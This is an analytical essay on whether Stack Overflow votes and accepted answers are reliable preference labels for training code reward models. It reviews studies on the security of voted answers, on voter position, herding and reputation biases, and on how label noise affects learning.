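The counts leave out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete the older ones, so the real fall is probably steeper. The number had nearly halved before ChatGPT appeared, so AI assistants are not the only cause. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to 2014, when the site began closing more questions and closing them faster.

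These are counts of questions, and people can still vote on old answers, though they probably do so less than before. In the company's 2026 survey, quoted by Slashdot, 64% of developers said they visited the site less often for simple questions. The company adds that developers also report asking more advanced questions and using the site to verify AI answers. If so, the remaining votes may come from people who check answers more carefully.

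*AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that users with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. Stack Overflow has also opened voting to newcomers, so the average vote in 2026 may reflect less expertise than one in 2014.

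Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT-generated answers in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, because too many of them were wrong but looked right. Votes are least reliable for such answers, at least when voters read the code without running it. The ban works only if people can recognize AI-written answers, so some recent preference pairs presumably compare text that no person wrote. The company has since launched a test version of a separate site, Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents share solutions and verify them. If the agents verify a solution by running it, their approval will be closer to execution feedback than to a vote.

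The fall in questions also changes the economic argument for votes, because almost all of the millions of free labels are already in the archive and few new ones will be added. At September's rate, the site would receive about 11,600 questions in a year, roughly the size of a single set of paid comparisons, and not all of them would get two answers with different scores.

Libraries released in 2026 will therefore have almost no votes. A reward model may still judge code for them sensibly if it has learned general habits from older answers, such as checking for missing values. KIberblick considers it an open question whether models can learn enough from documentation and code alone to make up for the missing discussions. New versions of old libraries may be a harder case, because many archived votes favor answers written for earlier versions. A developer could instead run the code against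 the current version, which would catch a removed function like append, or pay someone who uses the library to compare the answers.

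## Whether votes and acceptance track security

To learn whether votes favor secure answers, researchers have to judge the security of the code themselves and then look up its votes, because insecure code can run for years without an error. The most detailed attempt is the 2019 study by Fischer and colleagues, which covers 1,429 Java answers posted between 2008 and 2017.

### How the researchers chose and labeled the answers

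They worked in four steps:

1. They took questions with any of 93 tags related to Java or security and used a program to find code in the answers that calls a security library. This gave 25,855 snippets from 23,224 posts.
2. A second program grouped near-identical snippets. The researchers kept the 8,690 snippets that had at least one near copy elsewhere on the site.
3. They read all 8,690. About two thirds turned out to have nothing to do with security.
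4. They labeled an answer insecure if any of its snippets broke a rule on a fixed list. If an answer used a security library and broke no rule, they labeled it secure. This gave 644 insecure answers and 785 secure ones.

Keeping only code with copies made the reading manageable and favored posts that many people view, but it also removed most of the original posts, including any answer with unusual code. "Secure" here means only that the code contains none of the listed mistakes.

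| Kind of code | Examples of insecure code | Share insecure | Mean net votes, secure | Mean net votes, insecure | p-value of rank test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | Trusts all certificates; accepts any hostname; uses a version of the TLS protocol before 1.1 | 70% | 7 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Encryption with one shared key | Uses the old DES cipher; writes the key into the code | 46% | 5 | 7 | 0.29 |
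| Encryption with a public and a private key | RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits | 6% | 5 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Hashing (short fingerprints of data) | MD5 or SHA-1 for passwords or signatures | 29% | 5 | 14 | 0.26 |
| Random numbers | Predictable generator; fixed starting value | 48% | 1 | 21 | 0.04 |
| All | | 45% | 5 | 14 | 0.97 |

The trust-all answer belongs in the first row, which is both the largest category and the worst.

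### Why the averages mislead

Insecure answers averaged 14 net votes and secure answers 5, but this does not by itself show that the community prefers insecure code, because a few very popular answers could account for the difference. For example, if 100 secure answers and 99 insecure answers have 5 net votes each, and one more insecure answer has 905, the insecure average is 14, although the typical insecure answer is no more popular than the typical secure one. In the real data, a dozen insecure answers with about 500 net votes each would produce the whole gap.

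Fischer and colleagues also ran a Mann-Whitney test, which ignores how large the difference in votes is. In effect, it compares every insecure answer with every secure one and calculates how often the insecure answer has more votes, counting a tie as half. If votes were unrelated to security, this share would be about 50%. The p-value of 0.97 means that chance alone would produce a share at least as far from 50% as the observed one 97% of the time, so the observed share must have been almost exactly 50%. The margin of error for samples of this size is about three percentage points, though it is probably somewhat wider here because many of the answers contain copies of the same code.

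In this sample, votes were a very weak indicator of whether a post was secure. The paper's statement that insecure posts received higher scores is true only of the averages.

Training a reward model resembles the rank test more than the average, since its labels also ignore how far one answer outscores another. If secure answers outscored insecure ones 50% of the time, the labels would teach the model nothing about security. Very popular answers still matter because popular questions tend to attract many answers. If the top-voted of 30 answers is insecure, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk's method, which pairs every other answer with the top one, could produce 29 pairs that mark the insecure answer as chosen.

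Opposite tendencies in different categories could also average out to a neutral overall result. For encrypted connections, the p-value of 0.24 and the sample size imply that insecure answers won between about 41% and 59% of the comparisons. That is far below the 80% win rate imagined earlier for the trust-all answer, although that figure was for two answers to the same question. For random numbers, the reported effect size implies that insecure answers won about 79% of the time. However, that category has only about 30 answers, and testing five categories with no real differences gives a 23% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05.

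### Acceptance and reputation

Acceptance tracks security no better than votes do. Of the 536 accepted answers in the sample, 239 (44.6%) were insecure, compared with 644 (45.1%) of all 1,429 answers. Knowing that an answer was accepted therefore lowers the probability that it is insecure by half a percentage point. In random pairs of one accepted and one unaccepted answer where exactly one is insecure, the accepted answer is the secure one about 51% of the time. The similar estimate for misused Java functions was 56%.

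An answerer's reputation may be a better guide to security than Fischer and colleagues allow. They conclude that readers cannot rely on "trusted users", those with at least 20,000 reputation points, but their paper gives two different counts of these users' insecure answers. The introduction reports 26 of 72 (36%), and the results section reports 71 of 208 (34%). On the larger count, other users' answers were insecure about 47% of the time, and a gap of 13 percentage points in a sample this size is hard to attribute to chance. On the smaller count, the gap is about nine points, and chance could explain it.

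A one-in-three risk should not reassure a reader who wants to copy one answer. For someone building training labels, a 13-point difference would still be more useful than the vote or the acceptance mark. But the difference might only mean that trusted users answered fewer questions about certificates, the worst category for security. Across all authors, reputation was only negligibly related to security.

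### Comparing answers to different questions

Like the study of misused Java functions, the 2019 study mostly compares answers to different questions, which have different audiences. Threads with insecure answers had about twice as many views on average (36,580 against 18,713), and more readers usually means more votes. Two answers in the same thread have the same page views, so comparing them would remove this difference.

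Reusing the study's labels would not solve the problem, because few questions have more than one labeled answer. For *Just another copy and paste?*, a comparison with ChatGPT, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) downloaded the posts again and recovered 1,377 of the 1,429 answers. Those 1,377 answers came from 1,216 questions, so at most 161 questions can have more than one labeled answer, and some of those will have the same label on both. Someone would have to label the remaining answers in each thread.

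One thread shows how votes within a question could favor an insecure answer. In 2011, an asker who wanted a fast and simple way to encrypt text in Java accepted an answer that used DES. Commenters pointed out that DES is insecure, and a user posted a secure answer in 2013, but by then the DES answer had been collecting votes for about two years.

The secure answers were also not always useful. The largest group of near-identical secure snippets has 65 copies of code for logging in to Facebook from an Android app. According to Fischer and colleagues, most of them were relevant to the question but could not solve the problem, and askers accepted only 18. Voters had reason to pass over these answers even if they cared about security. If unhelpful answers are more common in the secure group, the overall figures may underestimate how much voters care about security. A better test would compare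 only secure and insecure answers that do what the asker wanted.

### When the standard moves

Some voters judged answers by the standards of their time. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, six used MD5, six trusted all certificates, and four used version 1.0 of TLS, the protocol for encrypted connections. Fischer and colleagues attribute part of this insecurity to attacks that became public in 2011 and 2012. That is a fair excuse for TLS 1.0 but a weaker one for MD5, because cryptographers had shown in 2004 how to produce two inputs with the same MD5 hash. Even so, answers recommending MD5 peaked in 2014.

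The researchers' standard is also out of date. Their rules accept TLS 1.1, which the internet's main standards body retired in 2021, so some answers they labeled secure would fail a review today. The two Fischer studies also treat SHA-1 differently. In 2017, Fischer and colleagues called code that used it secure because attackers could not easily exploit it, while the 2019 rules list it as insecure for passwords and signatures. Such choices help explain why the share of insecure answers varies so much between studies. It was 31% of answer snippets in the 2017 study and 45% of answers in the 2019 study.

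### Copies in Android apps

In a 2017 study, Fischer and colleagues searched 1.3 million free Android apps for code from Stack Overflow. They labeled 1,360 security-related answer snippets by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to label snippets from questions too. They used another program to search the apps for code with the same structure, constants and calls to security functions as the snippets.

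Votes were again a poor guide to security, with secure answers averaging 4.8 net votes and insecure ones 4.4. Votes were also at most slightly related to how often code was copied. Among insecure answers whose code appeared in apps, the most-copied quarter averaged 7.2 net votes and the least-copied quarter 6.4.

More surprisingly, insecure answers that carried a security warning averaged 15.5 net votes, while those without one averaged 6.2. If readers took the warnings seriously, the answers with warnings should have scored lower. The most likely explanation is that threads with warnings had more views, averaging 16,534 against 10,001 for the others. A larger audience brings both more votes and a better chance that one reader knows about security, but the person who writes the warning can cast only one downvote. Because the study measured each answer's votes at only one point in time, it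 can't show whether votes slowed after the warning appeared.

These averages need caution. The insecure answers averaged 4.4, but the groups with and without warnings both averaged more than that, which is impossible if the two groups together make up those answers. The figures probably come from different selections of snippets.

Among the apps themselves, 183,268 contained insecure code for encrypted connections, and only 441 contained secure code for the same purpose. One snippet accounts for nearly all of the insecure cases. It is an empty certificate checker like the one in the trust-all answer, and it matched 180,388 apps. Only 40,786 apps contained code from any answer, so the snippet must have matched a question, and votes on answers can hardly have spread it.

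Many of those developers may not have copied from the site. An empty checker has no internal structure to compare, so the program identified it by its method names and would match any app with an empty checker, wherever the developer got the idea. The study is good evidence that this kind of insecure code reached a great many users, but weaker evidence about where it came from.

### What changes with newer data

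All of these figures come from old copies of the site, and users can edit answers at any time. To see how much this matters, Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, found 42 studies of the security or quality of the site's code and repeated six on data from 2022 or 2023. Four gave significantly different results, while the findings of the two about Java cryptography still held.

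The two that held up are the 2017 study of Android apps and its follow-up. The 2019 study of votes was not among the six. The researchers could identify the original posts for 2,370 snippets from the 2017 study. By 2023, users had fixed nine of the insecure ones. In the follow-up's much larger set, edits after 2018 changed the security label of eight snippets. Jallow and Bugiel suspect that insecure snippets rarely improve because few users know enough to find and fix the mistakes.

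This makes it unlikely that edits have overturned the old labels. It does not show that the share of insecure code on the site has stayed the same, because the original classifier was not available and the researchers could not label new snippets. They counted 24,767 later answers with relevant tags, 88% as many as in the older data. The stability of the code also does not show whether vote counts have changed, since people kept voting.

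The Python result looks like good news for acceptance. In the original study, 9.8% of accepted answers contained at least one insecure snippet, and in the newer data only 2.2% did. One might conclude that askers have become better at choosing, or that the community has cleaned up its accepted answers. There are several reasons not to:

- The sample changed. It includes only questions that Python projects on GitHub link to, and the number of accepted answers rose from 7,444 to about 10,100. Dilution alone cannot explain the fall, however. The percentages imply about 730 insecure accepted answers before and about 220 after.
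- The improvement was not specific to accepted answers. The share of questions with any insecure answer fell almost as steeply, from 18.1% to 4.9%.
- A different measure moved the other way. Adding up the categories of insecure code gives about 3,700 affected snippets in the original study and 6,500 in the newer data, even though the total number of snippets fell by more than half.

It is hard to see how users repairing answers could explain all of this. A change in how the data divides posts into snippets seems at least as likely. Even a real fall in insecure accepted answers would show that acceptance tracks security only if unaccepted answers had improved less.

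Another of the six studies compares accepted with unaccepted answers, using posts about C, C++ and Android that users had edited at least once. It originally flagged 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of the others as insecure. When Jallow and Bugiel repeated the study on newer data, the rates were 7.72% and 6.61%, so accepted answers went from slightly better to slightly worse. Neither result reliably shows which group is safer, because most of the flags in the replication appear to be false alarms. When Jallow and Bugiel checked flagged posts by hand, only 11% were really insecure, against the 91% reported in the original study.

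Both versions still agree with the Java results that acceptance makes little difference to security. Reputation is not a useful signal of security outside Java either, since users with high reputations in the Python study and its replication were about as likely as others to post insecure code.

### Stack Overflow code and model code

If coding assistants already wrote secure code by default, it would matter less that votes can't be used to identify it. Hamer and colleagues gave questions from the 2019 study to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, and compared its answers with the community's. They ran CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaws, on both sets of answers. CodeQL requires code that compiles, which left 108 pairs of snippets.

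| | Stack Overflow | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets with at least one flaw | 83 of 108 | 87 of 108 |
| Total flaws | 302 | 248 |
| Flaws from risky cryptographic algorithms | 122 | 95 |
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 20 | 36 |

The model's snippets contained fewer flaws in total, and Hamer and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant. However, their test treats each flaw as a separate event, even though a single snippet can contain as many as 24. When they compared the snippets pair by pair, the difference was not significant. About the same number of snippets from each source had flaws, so a developer who copied one at random would have run a similar risk either way.

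CodeQL's list is also broader than the rules in the 2019 study. It includes general faults such as code that never runs, which is probably one reason 77% of the human snippets have a flaw here. The model's code may contain more passwords because the prompt asked for a complete program that would compile, so the model had to put something where the password goes.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and one response per question is a small sample. Newer studies use better designs. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026), which includes GPT-5.5, collects 30 programs for each of 36 descriptions of Java security tasks. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) compares human and model code task by task and separately counts each secure or insecure habit, such as using a strong password hash. Separate counts would show whether a model has inherited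 a particular mistake, which a total number of flaws cannot show.

*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) reports that models writing Rust repeat errors known from human code, such as hard-coded keys and weak randomness. They also make a new one by calling library functions that do not exist. The compiler will catch an invented function, but code with a hard-coded key or weak randomness compiles and runs. A reward model that scores such code must therefore have learned to tell secure code from insecure code, and the Java results suggest that it would not learn this from votes.

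### Where the site keeps its security knowledge

Stack Overflow's users know a good deal about security, but much of that knowledge is in the comments. Using an automatic classifier that may produce many false positives, Jallow and Bugiel found that about 4 million of 49 million comments (8%) concerned security. These comments were on 3.1 million posts, of which only 98,139 (about 3%) also had an edit whose description mentioned security. A reader may therefore find a warning in the comments that neither the code nor the vote count reflects.

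Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2025), in *SOSecure*, tested whether a model can use these warnings. They collected answers with at least one comment containing a word such as "vulnerable" or "deprecated". After a model writes code, their system finds answers with similar code, shows them to the model with their comments, and asks whether to revise the code. In one example, the model had written a web program that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the operating system. Their system found an answer where a commenter had warned against this, and the model rewrote its code.

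GPT-4o mini fixed 72%, 91% and 97% of the vulnerable programs in three test sets when given these discussions, compared with 49%, 57% and 38% when only asked to find and fix security flaws. The discussions also helped more than telling the model which official category of weakness to fix. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so a current one might need less help. Still, the comparison shows that the comments contain usable information about security, even where votes contain almost none.

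Some of that information may already reach models through their training text. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 300 Stack Overflow questions whose code had a vulnerability that the asker did not mention. For half of the questions, someone on the site had pointed out the problem. GPT-4 warned about the vulnerability in 40% of those cases, but in only 17% of the rest. Claude 3 and Llama 3 showed the same pattern at lower rates. In one case, the asker's Python code switched off certificate checking, much as the trust-all answer does in Java. All three models fixed an unrelated formatting error without mentioning the disabled certificate checking.

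The models may have memorized the warnings, or the flaws that people warned about may be obvious enough for models to detect too. The researchers also renamed variables and restructured the code in the half without warnings, which could have made its flaws harder to detect. If the models did learn from the warnings, they learned from text that preference pairs usually leave out.

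## How voters are biased, and why more votes may not help

A majority of 101 voters is almost always right, even if each is right only 60% of the time, as long as they judge independently. But Stack Overflow sorts answers by net votes and shows voters each answer's total beside it and its author's reputation and badges underneath. Any of these can influence a vote, whatever the answer contains.

Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, define three biases by imagining two identical answers:

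- Position bias: the answer higher on the page gets more votes.
- Herding, which they call social influence bias: the answer that already has more votes attracts more new ones.
- Reputation bias: the answer by the better-known author gets more votes.

Sorting answers by score can make an early lead grow. Suppose someone answers a question after ten minutes, and someone else posts a better answer an hour later. By then the quick answer has three votes and is at the top of the page. More readers see it there, some vote for it, and those votes keep it there. The better answer can fall further behind even if nobody who read both preferred the quick one.

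Readers in a hurry can reasonably trust the top answer, since it is often good. But when they upvote it because it is already at the top, they mostly repeat earlier votes, so a hundred such votes may contain little more information than the first five.

### What voters and askers rely on

*The Myopia of Crowds* looks for these shortcuts in votes cast in 250 Stack Exchange communities between 2009 and 2014, including 28 million on technical sites. The researchers worked out what the page looked like just before each vote and recorded twelve attributes of each answer, including its position, length, reading ease and author's reputation. They then used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each attribute was associated with an answer being chosen.

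Two of the strongest predictors were the answer's position on the page and its share of all the words in the answers, which roughly measures how much of the screen it fills. The author's reputation, the number of links and the answer's readability mattered little. The number of words in an answer had a slightly negative effect once the regression included its share of the words. Voters therefore don't seem to like long answers as such, but may just notice an answer that takes up more room than the others.

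Word share mattered more as the number of answers grew, at least outside the boards where users discuss the sites themselves. Position also seemed to matter more, but the researchers measured it as a fraction of the list, and they acknowledge that with plain ranks the effect would have shrunk.

Their prediction test is more convincing. They fitted the model to votes from before 2014 and used it to predict votes in 2014. When a page had many answers, the model's accuracy approached 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On those pages, a model that used only each answer's position did about as well. This may be because people read less carefully when there is more to read, or because questions with many answers attract less careful voters.

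Askers' choices were easier to predict than the votes people cast before the asker accepted an answer, which is the evidence that askers rely more on shortcuts. The site put accepted answers first, so an asker who chose an answer partly for its position could also move it higher. The higher position may be one reason why accepting an answer brought it more votes.

Voters may still be judging quality. If they judge well, the best answer rises to the top and deserves the votes it gets there. Researchers have to control the order of answers to separate the effect of position from the effect of quality.

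### Experiments on answer order

In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) ran an experiment with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw ten questions from a Stack Exchange site for people learning English and chose the answer they considered most correct for each. Each question came with either two or eight answers, and the researchers randomized the order of the answers for each worker.

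The analysis covered 270 workers who saw no scores and 228 who saw invented ones. The researchers told the second group that the scores showed how many people had chosen each answer, and always put the highest score at the top.

Without scores, workers shown eight answers preferred the first few, but those shown two preferred the last, a difference the researchers could not explain. With scores, workers preferred the answers listed first in both cases. They chose the first of two answers 58% of the time, and one of the first four of eight 68% of the time. The order was random, so unbiased workers would have chosen these answers about 50% of the time.

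The size of the invented score made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for position. An answer at the top with 90 votes did about as well as one at the top with 55. Workers seem to have responded to the answers being ranked, not to the size of the lead.

In the shorter 2018 version of the paper, the researchers compared the paid workers' choices with real votes on non-technical Stack Exchange sites, about 790,000 with two answers visible and 43,000 with eight. The share of votes at each position was similar, although the real answers had been ranked on merit and the experimental ones had not. The researchers suggest that position may affect votes more than quality does. The similarity is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because site members might rely more on quality and less on position than the paid workers did and still produce the same pattern.

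Programmers voting on code might also behave differently from people paid 50 cents to judge grammar, but Burghardt and colleagues were able to study programmers directly because Stack Overflow changed how it ordered tied answers in August 2009. Until then, the site had listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and afterwards it listed them in random order. The older of two tied answers therefore went from always appearing first to appearing first half the time. Any average difference in quality between older and newer answers should have stayed the same after the change, so a sudden fall in the older answers' share of votes would suggest that position affected voting.

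The researchers had about 200,000 Stack Overflow votes from before the change and 2.8 million from after it. They report that placing an answer even slightly higher could raise its chance of being chosen by up to 30% compared with random order, and that the number of answers on the page accounted for much of this effect. Herding cannot explain the difference, because the two answers being compared had equal scores.

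### When the better answer never catches up

In both of these studies, it is hard to tell which answer was better. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, avoided this problem by using questions with numerical answers, such as how many dots a picture contains or how much larger one shape is than another. They divided about 1,800 people evenly into three groups. The first group typed in their own estimates, the second chose between two proposed answers shown in random order, and the third did the same but was told that the first answer was the most popular.

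People chose the first answer 52% of the time without the popularity label and 59% of the time with it. The researchers then fitted a simple model of how someone chooses. With probability r, the person picks at random. Otherwise, with probability p, the person takes the first answer without judging it. In the remaining cases, the person picks whichever answer is closer to their own estimate. If s is the probability that the person's own estimate favors the first answer, then

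P(choose first) = r/2 + (1 − r)[p + (1 − p)s].

The popularity label made people follow the order more (p rose from 0.05 to 0.21) but guess less often (r fell from 0.28 to 0.08).

Now suppose that a site sorts two answers by votes and the worse one is on top. The better answer can overtake it reliably only if it wins more than half of the new votes from below. Writing s for the share of people whose own judgment favors the better answer, this requires (1 − p)s to be greater than 1/2, or

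s > 1 / (2(1 − p)).

With p = 0.2, the threshold is 62.5%. The table shows the results above and below this threshold, using r = 0.09 as in the researchers' simulations.

| Share whose own judgment favors the better answer | Its share of new votes when on top | Its share of new votes when below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 48% |
| 70% | 74% | 55% |
| 80% | 81% | 63% |

In the first row, whichever answer is on top tends to stay there, even though the same voters seemed reliable in large numbers when they judged independently. If the worse answer gets ahead, its lead grows by nearly 4 votes for every 100 cast, or about 700 after 20,000 votes. In the simulations, when the two answers were close in quality, the worse one was often still on top after 20,000 votes. This could happen without a head start, but a head start of 10 or 200 votes made it more likely.

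Above the threshold, more votes do help, but may do so slowly. At 70%, the better answer needs about 90 further votes on average to make up a deficit of 10, and few Stack Overflow questions get that many.

A developer who keeps only pairs with a wide margin would therefore not necessarily get better labels, because a self-reinforcing lead also produces wide margins. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found little benefit from wider margins.

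The exact threshold may not apply to Stack Overflow, where people can vote for several answers, vote answers down, or not vote at all, and where a programmer with a broken program has more reason to be careful than someone counting dots. A smaller p lowers the threshold, but if p is above zero, some pairs of answers will still be close enough in quality for the early leader to stay ahead.

### Estimating the biases from ordinary votes

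Dev and colleagues tried to measure all three biases without an experiment. They used the complete records of three Stack Exchange sites: English, Mathematics and Super User (which covers general computing). They left out Stack Overflow because it is much larger than the others.

Answers with more early votes also get more later votes, but good answers would get more of both even if voters did not herd. An ordinary regression, which estimates how later votes vary with early ones, therefore cannot separate the effect of herding from the effect of quality. The researchers could not control for quality because they had no measure of it.

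Instead they used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the suspected cause but affects the outcome in no other way. For early votes and position, they used how soon someone posted the answer and whether it came first, second or later. A prompt answer has more time to collect early votes, and the researchers assume that its promptness has no other effect on the votes it gets later. The method has three steps:

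1. Find the point at which a question's answers had received 5% of all their votes. Record each answer's net votes and position at that point, and its net votes afterwards.
2. Use the timing of the answers to predict their early votes and positions. Differences between these predictions come from timing and not, if the assumption holds, from quality.
3. Estimate how the later votes vary with the predicted early votes and positions, taking the author's reputation into account as a rough measure of skill.

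| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instrumental variables | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instrumental variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

Larger numbers mean stronger effects. The ordinary regression overstated herding by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It understated position bias by a factor of almost two on English, but hardly at all on Mathematics. This is probably because early votes and position rise together, so the regression attributed some of position's effect to early votes.

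Dev and colleagues also moved the cutoff from 5% of the votes to 30%, and both effects became smaller. They conclude that the first few votes matter most. But the effects may have shrunk partly because a later cutoff leaves fewer votes to influence.

To measure reputation bias, they used the popularity of the questions each answerer had answered before, because someone who happens to answer popular questions collects more reputation and badges than an equally skilled person who answers obscure ones. Reputation points had only a small effect on votes. Gold badges, the rarest kind, had a large effect, which ordinary regression understated by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. The result for points fits reasonably well with *The Myopia of Crowds*, which also found that points mattered little but did not look at badges.

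The results depend on assumptions that nobody can test with these data. Skilled users may answer sooner, which would make quick answers better on average, and reputation is an imperfect correction for that. Users may also become popular because they are good at choosing popular questions. The position results are unclear too. The paper's worked example numbers the top answer 1, and on that scale a positive coefficient would mean that lower-placed answers gain more votes. The researchers' interpretation makes sense only if they reversed the scale.

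The effects of position and early votes are also hard to separate because the site uses votes to decide an answer's position. According to *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025), earlier methods for correcting votes could not remove both biases at once.

Reputation bias may do less harm than the other biases. In Fischer and colleagues' Java sample, the most trusted users wrote a smaller share of insecure answers than other users did. A voter who trusts a familiar name might therefore pick the safer answer without knowing why it is safer. But a dataset builder can look up the author's reputation, so a vote based only on reputation adds no new information.

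### The author's gender

Voters also see a username, which often suggests whether the author is a man or a woman. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* uses a program to estimate what gender a reader would infer from a user's name and country. Among people who answered questions between 2017 and 2024, those with male-sounding names had an average reputation of 1,529, compared with 973 for those with female-sounding names. Answers from users with male-sounding names also had higher average net votes, at 2.04 against 1.69.

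The researchers tested whether askers favored men, using 24,496 questions that had answers from both men and women by the time the accepted answer appeared. Five language models ranked the answers without seeing who had written them. If askers favored men, they should have accepted a different answer from the one a model ranked first more often when a woman had written the top-ranked answer than when a man had.

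Askers did not consistently favor men's or women's answers. For Llama 3, one of the models, they accepted a man's answer over a woman's top-ranked one in 14.3% of cases and did the reverse in 15.6%. The gap was below two percentage points for every model, including in a second, larger set of questions. The researchers conclude that men's and women's answers are equally good and that men have more reputation mainly because they post more.

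The models measure quality imperfectly, since they agreed with human raters on only 54% to 76% of a sample of questions. Random errors in their rankings would also make a real bias look smaller. Votes are also a separate measure from acceptance, and men's answers had higher average net votes even on questions that both men and women had answered, which the researchers interpret as a subtle bias in voting. Men also posted first slightly more often and had more reputation, so some of the gap could come from position and reputation bias even if no voter considered gender.

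### Votes that people trade or fake

Users also have a reason to cheat for reputation, because companies use the site to recruit experts. Some open extra accounts to vote for themselves, or join a voting ring whose members upvote each other's posts. Stack Overflow searches for suspicious patterns and cancels the votes it catches.

Even a very small voting ring can change a label. Two false upvotes raise both an answer's net votes and its score under Askell and colleagues' rule from 0 to 2. That puts it ahead of a better answer with one honest upvote. The same two votes would rarely matter on a question where answers have hundreds. Dataset builders can do little about this themselves, because the public copy of the site's data does not show who cast each upvote or downvote.

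There does not seem to be a good estimate of how many false votes remain in the data. But unless people who cheat also write in a recognizable way, their votes will sometimes favor one kind of answer and sometimes another. A reward model can recover from such errors much more easily than from a preference that most voters share.

### Why random errors wash out and shared preferences do not

Suppose that careful judges would prefer A to B with probability P, and that something then flips each label with probability e, regardless of what the answers contain. The dataset will show A winning either because the judge chose A and the label survived, or because the judge chose B and the label flipped:

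observed preference = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed preference − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(P − 1/2).

As long as e is below one half, the observed preference is on the same side of 50% as the true one, so A still comes out ahead if it is truly preferred. But the margin is smaller and takes more data to detect. The sampling error in a win rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so if the margin is multiplied by (1 − 2e), the number of pairs must grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)².

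| Share of labels flipped (e) | Observed win rate if the true rate is 90% | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 74% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 58% | 25 times |
| 45% | 54% | 100 times |

For example, about 96 clean labels are enough to distinguish a true preference of 60% from an even split at 95% confidence. If 30% of the labels are flipped, it takes about 600. Public datasets are about a hundred times larger than paid ones, so by this calculation their size could make up for as many as 45% of the labels being flipped. If the errors are random, this is a strong argument for using votes.

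Random flips also bring the reward model's scores closer together. An answer that beats its rival in 90% of comparisons should score about 2.2 points higher, but if flips lower the observed rate to 66%, it scores only about 0.7 points higher. The smaller gap does not affect best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, the developer can multiply the scores to compensate.

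Now suppose instead that voters like some feature of an answer, such as brevity, for its own sake. Let q(A) be the answer's real quality and f(A) be 1 if the answer is short and 0 if it is not. If voters add a bonus b for short answers, then

P(A over B) = sigmoid(q(A) − q(B) + b[f(A) − f(B)]).

A reward model that fits these votes perfectly will give each answer a score of q + bf. It cannot separate the bonus from the quality, because both affect every label in the same way.

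If a long, careful answer is half a point better than a short one, but voters give short answers a one-point bonus, the careful answer wins 38% of the time instead of 62%. After 100 such pairs, a researcher could say with 95% confidence that its win rate is between about 28% and 47%. After 10,000 pairs, the range narrows to 37% to 39%, because the extra data measures the voters' taste more precisely but doesn't correct their bias.

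Length, formatting, and the convenience of code that skips a security check are obvious candidates for such a bonus. Wang and colleagues examined length and formatting in their own vote-trained models.

### Does position leave a trace in the text?

Someone who favors votes could accept all the evidence on position bias and still argue that it does little harm. A reward model's input includes the text of the question and answers, but not where an answer stood on the page, how many votes it had at the time, or who wrote it. If none of these can be guessed from the text, the model can't learn to prefer them, and their effects on votes should act like random noise.

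The reply is correct when position is unrelated to what the answers contain. Suppose being on top is worth one point. Also suppose the careful answer from the last example, which is half a point better, is on top in half of all similar pairs. It wins 82% of the time when it is on top and 38% when it is below, for an average of 60%, compared with 62% without position bias. The reward model still learns the right order and needs only about 60% more data.

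Even if votes never correct the order on a single page, a reward model may still learn the right preference from thousands of pages. Collecting more votes on the same question would not help much, but adding more questions would. This only works if the better answer wins somewhat more often than the worse one. If whichever answer started on top always won, and the better answer started there half the time, the labels would contain no information about quality.

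The pairs also have to be reasonably independent. Under Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk's pairing method, a single lucky early vote can produce many wrong labels, so the number of questions is a better guide than the number of pairs to how much the errors average out.

The reply fails when an answer's position is correlated with its text. On a site that sorts by votes, early answers tend to hold the top places, and an answer written in five minutes is often shorter, less tested, and less likely to handle unusual inputs than one that took an hour. If the quick answer in the example is on top in 80% of pairs instead of half, the careful answer wins only about 47% of the time. The labels then favor the quick answer, although no voter preferred quick answers as such. The order reverses once the quick answer is on top in more than about 72% of pairs.

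A one-point bonus is large for a single vote. The popularity label in the 2020 experiment was worth only about 0.4 points. But a training label depends on total votes, and an early lead can turn a small advantage in each vote into a large advantage in the total.

Age is probably the clearest example of a positional advantage that shows in the text, because older answers often call functions that newer ones avoid. In the thread about encrypting text in Java, for example, the insecure answer had a two-year head start, and its code named its outdated cipher, DES. If that happens in enough threads, a reward model can learn to favor the older method, even if every voter liked both methods equally.

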